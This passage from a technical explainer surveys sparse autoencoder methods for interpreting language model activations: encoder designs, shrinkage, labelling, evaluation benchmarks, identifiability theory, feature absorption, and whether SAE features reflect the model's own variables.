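This shortcut makes the coefficients less accurate. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot always find the best sparse description, even when the activation contains enough information to recover it. The earlier example of three atoms in a plane, pointing right, up and along the diagonal between them, shows the problem. Two units of "right" produce the activation (2, 0), two units of "up" produce (0, 2), and 1.41 units of the diagonal atom produce (1, 1). The diagonal latent should be active only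 for (1, 1). But its reading is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so its reading at (1, 1), which is halfway between the other two points, is the average of its readings there. If the latent is off at (2, 0) and (0, 2), both readings are zero or less, so their average is too, and the latent is also off at (1, 1). No choice of weights avoids this, but a search that compares whole descriptions can find the right one for all three activations.

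An SAE can learn a good dictionary even if its encoder is poor. A researcher can train the SAE, keep its atoms, and replace the encoder with a search for the best coefficients for each activation. O'Neill and colleagues also tried encoders with an extra layer on GPT-2 activations and found the resulting latents easier to interpret.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of activations, whereas a separate search for each one would take a lot of compute. They also worried that classical methods might be "too strong" and recover variables that the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model could plausibly extract whatever the SAE extracts, though it may not use it.

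### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also makes latents less active than they should be. Suppose an activation consists of one atom of length 1 with a true strength of 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the SAE gives the latent an activity of $a$, the loss is

$$(2 - a)^2 + 0.4a$$

The correct activity, $a = 2$, gives no error and a penalty of 0.80. An activity of 1.8 gives an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. The slope of the loss, $-2(2-a) + 0.4$, is zero at 1.8, so this is the minimum.

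In general, the best activity for a single latent is its true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if the strength is smaller than that. Here $\lambda/2$ is 0.2, so shrinkage removes a tenth of a strength of 2 but half of a strength of 0.4. It also affects experiments, because a researcher who ablates the latent by subtracting 1.8 units of its atom leaves 0.2 units in the activation.

Multiplying the activities by a correction factor only partly fixes the problem. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the penalty also makes the SAE learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. They attributed this to the encoder's two tasks: deciding which latents are active, which requires some pressure towards sparsity, and estimating how strong they are, where the same pressure only introduces errors. Their gated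 SAE separates the tasks and penalizes only the first. On models with up to seven billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the activities similarly well. In a small double-blind study, raters found the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

### Other rules for sparsity

The gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with one encoder and JumpReLU in place of ReLU. JumpReLU leaves a reading unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 2 remains 2 and a reading of 0.4 becomes 0. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also remove the weak reading, but it would reduce the strong one to 1.5. Later in 2024, several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind trained JumpReLU SAEs with a separate learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0 itself. A small change in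 a threshold usually changes nothing, so they had to train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

In TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted at OpenAI, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, so the researcher can choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping the atoms and the choice of active latents fixed and searching for activities that gave a better reconstruction. These were higher on average than the original activities for ordinary SAEs, but no more likely to be higher than lower for TopK.

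TopK also solves the problem with the three atoms in a plane, because whether a latent stays active depends on the values of the others. Suppose $k$ is 1 and each latent takes the dot product of the input with its own atom. At (1, 1), the diagonal latent has a value of 1.41 and the others have 1, so TopK keeps the diagonal latent. At (2, 0), the diagonal latent is still at 1.41, but TopK keeps "right", which has a value of 2.

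The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ active latents, although a comma may need fewer than a technical term. Gao and colleagues thought fixing only the average number would be better. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, does this by pooling the readings from a whole batch. If $k$ is 32 and the batch has 1,000 activations, it keeps the 32,000 largest readings, so some activations can keep more than 32 and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so the result for one token does not depend on the others in the batch.

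Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem: in a large dictionary, the pressure for sparsity can favour replacing one general latent with many specific ones, or leaving the general latent inactive on inputs where a specific one fires. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation. For example, the first 1,000 latents might form the smallest dictionary, the first 4,000 the next, and all 16,000 the largest. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from every dictionary. The early latents have to cover general patterns because the smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. The nesting usually makes the full dictionary's reconstruction slightly worse.

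### Labelling the latents

A trained SAE gives each latent a number and a direction, but no description. The usual way to produce a description is to look at the texts that activate the latent most strongly and work out what they have in common. Because there are thousands or millions of latents, researchers leave this to a language model, as OpenAI did with neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded how active a latent was at every token. They selected the 20 fragments with the highest activity and showed five of them to GPT-4, which wrote an explanation of the latent. Using this explanation but not the recorded activities, GPT-3.5 then predicted the latent's activity in five other high-activity fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Among the first five latents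 in one dictionary, an explanation about the letter "W" scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one about "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

The text that activates a latent most strongly can be misleading about what the latent responds to in general, as it can for a neuron, so Bricken and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activity. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores highly for it, even though the latent doesn't fire on most uses of the word. This mistake becomes more common in larger dictionaries, where latents are more specific and a few random text fragments are unlikely to include the cases where the label fails.

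It is also hard to check whether a latent fires every time its supposed concept appears. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) could easily use a model to judge whether the texts that activated a latent matched its label. The reverse test was harder because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about the concept.

### The results that made SAEs popular

The first SAEs that Cunningham and colleagues labelled were small. One set had 1,024 latents for the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. On average, labels for the latents scored much better than labels for individual coordinates, random directions or principal components, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

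Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents could pinpoint the information behind a model's answer. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should predict "Bob". They ran the larger Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the activities of the latents, and patched them into the original run a few at a time. They had to patch fewer latents than principal components to change the prediction, so the latents separated the relevant information more cleanly. But the dictionaries lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

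Bricken and colleagues focused on 4,096 latents for the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer transformer. One of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant he could not guess what a typical neuron represented.

Their most thorough case study was of a latent for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron behaved similarly, and the closest match responded to a mixture of languages. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The case study tested both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the output, but the researchers chose it partly because Arabic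 script is easy to detect automatically.

The method had not yet been shown to work on a large commercial model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, leaving roughly 12 million. In a random sample, the remaining latents were still clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

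One latent in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. In the steering experiment described earlier, Templeton and colleagues fixed this latent at ten times its highest recorded activity, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to an unrelated question. They had labelled the latent from texts in which it was active, so its effect on Claude's answer was an independent test of the label.

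A latent for errors in code provides more specific evidence. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers raised its activity, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, and raising its activity led Claude to claim that a function for multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. These effects are harder to explain as a general pull towards a topic, because the interventions changed the result of a particular calculation in the way expected from the latent's label.

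In June, Gao and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Their SAEs' reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents and computing power. But they conceded that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

Gao and colleagues also showed how much an SAE's apparent quality depends on the measure. A common score, loss recovered, compares the damage to the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations with the damage when the activations are all set to zero. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79%, and the one for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text about as well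 as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

### How researchers evaluate SAEs in 2026

The most common measures are still L0 and loss recovered, which researchers usually plot against each other. They are easy to calculate, but a better balance between them does not always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single latent, by having an atom for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about how the activations are organized.

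For this reason, researchers now also use tests of whether latents correspond to known concepts and whether changing them has the intended effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys the field in terms of recoverability, interpretability and utility. The best-known collection of tests is SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites it along with several of the earlier tests it draws on. SAEBench has eight measures:

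| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered and L0 | How well the model predicts text from the reconstructions, and how many latents they need |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to pick out the texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier that sees only one or a few latents can detect a known concept, such as the language of a text |
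| Feature absorption | How often a general latent, such as one for words beginning with S, fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating latents for gender stops a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the latents for one concept harms the detection of that concept and leaves others alone |
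| RAVEL | Whether patching latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents can remove the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject and preserve the rest |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability measure only what latents respond to. RAVEL and unlearning come closer to testing what the model uses, because they change its activations and measure the effect on its answers. But a good score on either shows only that the latents give some control over the chosen facts.

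Which SAE is best often depends on the measure. When Karvonen and colleagues compared different types, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the others on reconstruction and sparsity but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

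## Whether there is one correct dictionary

If a dictionary's atoms are the network's own units, two SAEs trained separately on the same network should find the same atoms. Agreement would be weak evidence that the atoms are those units, because principal components analysis also finds the same directions every time on the same data, and nobody thinks a language model computes with them. Disagreement would be stronger evidence against the claim, because two different lists of atoms cannot both be the list of the network's features.

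### When the true atoms are the only answer

Under some conditions, sparse coding has only one solution. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the problem of finding the coefficients when the dictionary is known from the problem of finding the dictionary itself.

Take a known dictionary $W$, and suppose that every activation is a sum of at most $k$ atoms. Two lists of coefficients, $z$ and $z'$, produce the same activation only if $W(z-z')=0$. Each list has at most $k$ nonzero entries, so their difference has at most $2k$. The coefficients are therefore unique if $W$ turns no such difference into zero, except when the two lists are identical. A standard condition that guarantees this is the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for some $\delta$ below 1,

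$$(1-\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Wv\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2$$

for every list $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse lists, so it cannot shrink one to nothing.

In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the coefficients are unique if only one feature is ever active, because no two of the five directions lie on the same line. They are no longer unique if two features can be active at once, because A and C with coefficients of 1 give the same activation as B with a coefficient of 0.62.

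The number of dimensions needed to recover the features depends mostly on how many are active at once. If the features have random directions, about $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions are enough for $n$ features with $k$ active at once, up to a constant factor. With a million features and 100 active, that is about 920 dimensions. The constant was around 2 in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, which raises the figure to roughly 1,800, well below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model. So superposition alone doesn't necessarily make features unrecoverable.

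Finding the dictionary is harder, because the data also have to be varied. If two features always occur together, no method can tell them apart. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong result for the ideal case. Suppose that $M$ atoms describe every activation exactly, with at most $K$ active at once, and that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ atoms at many different strengths. Then any other dictionary with the same size and sparsity contains the same atoms in a different order. No dictionary can manage with fewer active atoms, and one with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once. (The theorem considers only dictionaries that keep sparse lists distinguishable, in roughly the sense above.)

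Nobody can check these conditions on a language model. The true number of active features is unknown, most combinations of features don't appear in real text, and activations may not be exact sums of atoms. The theorems also describe the best possible dictionary, which training may never reach.

### Tests with known atoms

Researchers can test SAEs on synthetic activations, where they know the atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random atoms, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the atoms were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the atoms. BatchTopK, one of those three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%.

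In a second version, some atoms were far more common than others, as seems to be true in real models. TopK then found 43% of the atoms and the other designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing their reconstructions would not reveal which SAE had found more atoms.

This test may be unfairly hard. By the rule above, 20 active atoms out of 3,200 require about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the activations had. TopK's success in the first version shows that the atoms could be learned there, but in the second version, 43% may be closer to the limit than it looks.

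*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a test that had enough dimensions by the same rule. It used 64 dimensions, and the rule calls for about 55 when there are 256 atoms and at most about 8 are active on average. Plascencia trained 200 ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered the whole dictionary, and only 0.42% of the atoms had a close match. In the SAEs with 256 latents, the number of active latents was 12 to 28 times the number of active atoms. Training for twice as long at one setting made almost no difference.

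Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on the latents could still detect a familiar feature when it appeared in a new combination. In a small version of their set-up, feature 1 occurs with feature 2 during training, and feature 2 with feature 3, but feature 1 never occurs with feature 3. At test time, feature 1 appears with feature 3. A classifier that relies on feature 2 to detect feature 1 can do well in training but fail on this new combination.

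With the true dictionary and a separate search for each activation's coefficients, the classifier was right about 97% of the time, even with 10,000 features. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations. The SAEs' atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, so recovery barely improved when Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's atoms and replaced its encoder with the search. They tested the encoder because O'Neill and colleagues had proved that a single pass cannot always find the best description.

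Classical dictionary learning of the kind Olshausen and Field used did better on small problems. With up to 500 features, its classifier was right 92% of the time on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of features, it also failed to learn the atoms. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, it averaged 95.8% on eight text classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. These tasks did not test new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from real text. The failure on new combinations has so far been shown only on synthetic data.

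### Different seeds, sizes and networks

With a real network, researchers can compare dictionaries with each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents had a counterpart in a run with another seed. TopK SAEs were less consistent across seeds than ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, however, TopK was the best at finding the true atoms.

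One reply is that the instability mostly affects rare latents. This is plausible because rare features contribute little to the loss, and the synthetic SAEs found common atoms first. Peng and colleagues also found that common latents were more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on other data, although they did not test different seeds. Even so, most features in a long list would be rare, so a method that is stable only for common features cannot produce the complete list that some safety proposals need.

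The dictionary an SAE learns depends on its size as well as its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared small and large SAEs by "stitching", or inserting latents from a large SAE into a small one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the small SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there and can only replace the small SAE's own version. They found latents of both kinds, so the small dictionaries were incomplete and the large ones partly repeated them.

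To test whether the large dictionaries were closer to the true units, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the atoms of the first. Many atoms were sums of others. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Peng and colleagues reached the opposite view by treating the latents of their largest dictionary as the atoms and expressing the latents of smaller ones as mixtures of them. A puzzling latent in a dictionary of 4,096, which responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers film franchise, decomposed into separate latents for the word "transform", the franchise, electrical transformers and other concepts. Latents from a dictionary of either size can therefore be sums of latents from the other, and neither result shows which ones the network uses. A model could have a single variable for Einstein whose direction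 overlaps with "scientist" only because the two have similar effects on later layers.

Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. A dictionary with one latent for mathematics may be right for sorting documents, and one with separate latents for topology and geometry may be better for studying how a model answers exam questions. This is a reasonable way to use SAEs, but it means treating the dictionary as a description chosen for a purpose and giving up the claim that its atoms are the network's own.

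In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. By automated scores, the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The latents from the random networks cannot reflect learned variables, because those networks had learned nothing. Text itself has sparse structure, and a random network preserves some of it. A latent for one particular word would score well in either kind of network, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat such scores as evidence of what a model has learned.

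### Random dictionaries and blunt benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had frozen random atoms. The second had frozen random encoder weights, which largely fixed in advance what each latent responded to. In the third, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

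The third version came close to normal SAEs on everything. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for normal SAEs. Its latents scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, against 0.90, and it matched or beat normal SAEs on RAVEL, the fact-editing test. Taken at face value, this suggests that it hardly matters which directions an SAE learns.

But a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning. An atom at that limit is 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can set freely. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so an atom with a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction is far from random.

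The two fully frozen versions are the fairer baselines. As one would hope, they explained less of the variance than normal SAEs (only 58–60%) and scored lower on RAVEL (about 0.6, compared with more than 0.7). But on sparse probing, fixed random atoms did as well as learned ones at one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. With tens of thousands of latents, one will probably correlate with almost any concept.

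Part of the tie may be due to the tests. Chanin (2026) checked six of the measures in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* When Chanin repeated the standard single-latent probing test on one SAE with different seeds, the scores varied enough that a gap between two single runs would have to be about 0.035 to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' headline figures for that test are 0.69 for the baseline and 0.72 for the normal SAE, a gap of about 0.03.

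Chanin also tested the benchmarks on synthetic SAEs whose true quality was known. Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well but couldn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, it gave nearly all of them more than 99% on common features, although the average similarity between their atoms and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two other measures looked unsound:

- Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had learned the true atoms.
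- Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

When the tests ablated 500 latents, the scores on both measures fell as SAEs trained longer. Chanin recommends dropping both measures, so any ranking of SAE designs that relies on them needs rechecking. The most reliable measure was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

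When a random dictionary scores as well as a learned one on a test, a high score on that test is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. The tie does not show that the two dictionaries are equally good, because an insensitive test can miss differences between them. Korznikov and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of the method.

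### Dogs and labradors

Even a perfectly trained SAE can leave out a feature that the network has. This happens most clearly when one concept is a special case of another.

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular unit vectors, $d$ and $l$. A poodle produces the activation $d$, and a labrador, which is also a dog, produces $d + l$. The desired dictionary has one atom for each direction. For a labrador, both latents have an activity of 1, so the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$.

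Suppose the labrador atom instead points along $d + l$. The sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single latent with an activity of 1.41 reconstructs the labrador perfectly, and the dog latent can stay off. The penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$, and nothing changes for poodles. Training therefore favours a dog latent that fires for every dog except labradors. This is called feature absorption, because the specific latent also represents the general feature on the inputs where it fires.

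The effect can also be partial. If "dog" has strength 2 on some labrador, the combined atom supplies one unit of it and the dog latent supplies the other. The penalty is $2.41\lambda$ instead of $3\lambda$, and the dog latent is still active but weaker than it should be.

The combined atom also has an advantage under sparsity constraints other than the L1 penalty. A penalty on the number of active latents would fall from two to one, and a TopK SAE could use the freed latent to reconstruct something else. But the advantage depends on the hierarchy. If "labrador" sometimes occurred without "dog", the combined atom would add "dog" to the reconstruction when it was absent from the input.

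Feature splitting takes the same process further. A larger dictionary has room for "dog and labrador", "dog and poodle" and so on, just as it might have an atom for blue triangles instead of separate ones for colour and shape. Once every breed has its own atom, the general latent has nothing left to do and disappears. Bricken and colleagues saw this when a latent for Base64 text in a small SAE gave way to several in a larger one, for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. (A variable that a network arranges along a curve can also split, for a different reason.)

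### What the theory predicts

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that this outcome is general in dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. Roughly, two latents can coexist at an optimum if each still varies over its full range while the other is off. Independent features meet this condition, as do mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", provided each is absent at least half the time. "Dog" and "labrador" do not meet it, because "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, and no choice of distinct directions for the two atoms can fix this. Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by turning the hierarchy into exclusive categories, one of which, in absorption, is "dogs of no other listed breed".

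Dorrell then checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French text or computer code, which differed from its training data. The objective would therefore produce a flat list of latents whether or not the network has a general variable for dogs, so a missing dog latent is no evidence that the network lacks one. The theory also implies that splitting never leads to a complete dictionary, because with enough atoms the penalty is lowest when a single latent accounts for each activation.

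These results describe the dictionary that is optimal for the training objective and do not account for the limits of the encoder. Plascencia included pairs of features in which one never occurred without the other, and found none of the merged atoms that theory predicts for the optimum in the simplest case. SAEs can fail to learn even the flawed dictionary that is optimal for their objective.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. Their "recovery principle" is that larger dictionaries recover more of the true atoms, starting with the most common. An atom is sure to be recovered once it is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore persist in every larger one, and a general latent lost to splitting should eventually come back.

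In two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, about 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 atoms. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their atoms, whereas principal components shared at most 15% and usually almost none. Agreement across collections is better evidence than agreement on the same data, because it shows that the atoms do not just summarize one collection.

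Latents that vanished as the dictionary grew sometimes returned at larger sizes. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, its closest equivalent responded to only 24% of words beginning with "ab", because a more specific latent responded instead. In a dictionary of 131,072, the closest equivalent responded to 95% of them. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one, so the main cause was probably too strict a limit on the number of active latents.

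The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different objectives. Dorrell's L1 penalty is always higher when two latents represent a labrador than when one does. Peng and colleagues assume a cap on the number of active latents, so a second latent adds no penalty if the cap equals the true number of active features. Separate atoms are then better, because they can represent a strong "dog" with a weak "labrador" as well as the reverse, while a combined atom fixes the ratio. The optimistic prediction therefore depends on choosing roughly the right sparsity, and nobody knows the network's true sparsity. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the prediction on other kinds of representation, such as the residual stream.

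### Building the hierarchy in

Another option is to design the SAE so that general and specific latents can coexist. Matryoshka SAEs do this indirectly, through nested dictionaries. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) does it explicitly, by arranging the latents in layers and assigning most of them a parent in an earlier layer. A latent can be active only when its parent is, so "labrador" cannot fire without "dog". The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first layer alone, the first two together, and so on. The first of these errors is computed without the second layer, so a "dog" latent in the first layer has to help reconstruct labradors.

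Cao and colleagues also show that firing only when the parent does is not enough to make a latent a genuine child. One latent for times and weekdays appeared to have a child for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on political words. They therefore also require both atoms to point partly in the direction of the child concept. By this standard, Tree SAEs learned many more genuine pairs than earlier designs. At many sizes, they also matched or beat the best earlier designs on absorption and splitting.

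Some of that success follows from the design. In a Tree SAE, a child latent can be active only when its parent is, whether or not the network itself has such a hierarchy. Any parent activity above zero satisfies this rule, so a parent latent for dogs could meet it while contributing almost nothing, although the layered loss discourages this. Chanin did not audit SAEBench's absorption test, so whether it can reliably compare these designs is still an open question.

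*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tests directly for partial absorption, in which a parent weakens as its child strengthens. Grandien and colleagues examined SAEs trained on visual data, including designs that impose a hierarchy during training. The latents were generally a sensible basis for hierarchies, but both complete and partial absorption systematically made those hierarchies worse.

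## Features of the activations and features of the model

Matryoshka and Tree SAEs organize their latents differently from ordinary SAEs but learn from the same data, the activations at one place in the network. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that these data are not enough to identify the variables a network uses, however well the SAE is trained. They wrote the essay at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that was developing a rival method based on a network's weights.

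### The argument

Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish two things that researchers call features. *Features of the activations* help explain the statistical structure of the activations at a layer. One way to define them precisely is to find the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. *Features of the model* are the variables that the network's own computations use. More precisely, they are the features that give the simplest graph of the whole computation, where each node is a feature and an edge connects two features if one helps to compute the other. A simple graph has few edges and separate groups of nodes for circuits that do different things. Nobody can compute either definition exactly for a large model, and the second depends on what counts as simple.

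An SAE's loss depends only on activations, so it is low whenever the dictionary describes them accurately with few active latents. Activations inherit structure from the network's inputs, and later layers don't use all of it. Which structure they use depends on their weights, which are not part of the activations. The dictionary with the lowest loss may therefore consist of features of the activations that are not features of the model, and this could not be detected from the loss. The same problem applies to principal components analysis and to studying neurons one layer at a time.

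*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raised this worry earlier and more tentatively. Its author pointed out that an SAE solves a compression problem and worried, though not confidently, that the solution reflects the dataset instead of the model. Chughtai and Bushnaq add four cases that show how an SAE's features could differ from the model's.

### Structure that the model ignores

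In the simplest case, a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes a function of them. Every input in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated.

Suppose that $y = x^2$ throughout the data and the network computes $x + y$. Activations that hold $x$ and $y$ then lie along a parabola. An SAE with enough latents would divide the parabola into pieces, perhaps with one latent for inputs near (2, 4), even though the network only adds two numbers. A different network might ignore $y$ and compute $x + x^2$. Both networks return 6 for (2, 4), and they agree on every other input in the data. They differ only on inputs off the parabola, such as (2, 1), where the first returns 3 and the second returns 6.

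Text reflects more relationships in the world than any finite model can learn to use. Many of the unused ones will still be present in the model's activations, so explaining the activations completely could be harder than explaining the model completely. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on the dataset used to train it, which would be odd if the latents reflected only the model.

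The best evidence for this case is that Heap and colleagues found interpretable latents in transformers with random weights. But such a network has not learned to use any structure, so the result does not show how much unused structure remains in a trained one. Training rewards a language model for using any relationship that helps predict the next token, so the unused share should be smaller than in the two-number example.

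### A curve in 500 pieces

If the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space, an SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve well by giving each latent a short segment. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this behaviour on a circle, where SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents give each latent an arc, and adding latents slightly reduces the loss. According to Chughtai and Bushnaq, SAEs trained on activations from the start of GPT-2 small also find a family of latents that divide up a curve representing a token's position in the text.

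The later layers may divide the same curve differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq suppose that the model uses 100 directions, which approximate most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does but some crucial parts more finely. If the curve represents position in a text of 1,000 tokens, the SAE might spread its 500 latents evenly, one for every two tokens. If the model needs exact positions only near the beginning, it could use one direction for each of the first 50 tokens and another 50 for the remaining 950. The SAE would then have a single latent for tokens 3 and 4, which have separate directions in the model, and nine or ten latents for a later stretch of 19 tokens that share one direction.

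The mismatch arises because the SAE's loss most favors segments that are common and widely spaced, whereas the model's training favors distinctions that improve its predictions. A researcher who studied the 500 latents one at a time would probably not notice that they lie on a curve.

### Colour and shape

In the third case, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers read colour and shape independently, so the model has two variables with two values each. An SAE with four latents could match this with one latent each for blue, red, square and circle, or it could instead have one latent for each of the four kinds of object.

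Suppose the directions for colours and shapes are perpendicular and have length 1, so that a blue square produces the activation $b + s$, which has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With separate latents for "blue" and "square", the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent for "blue square" lowers it to $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four objects perfectly, so the joint latents give the SAE a lower loss for any positive $\lambda$.

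Unlike a labrador, which is always a dog, a blue thing is not always square. The SAE can still merge blue and square because it has enough latents to give every combination its own latent.

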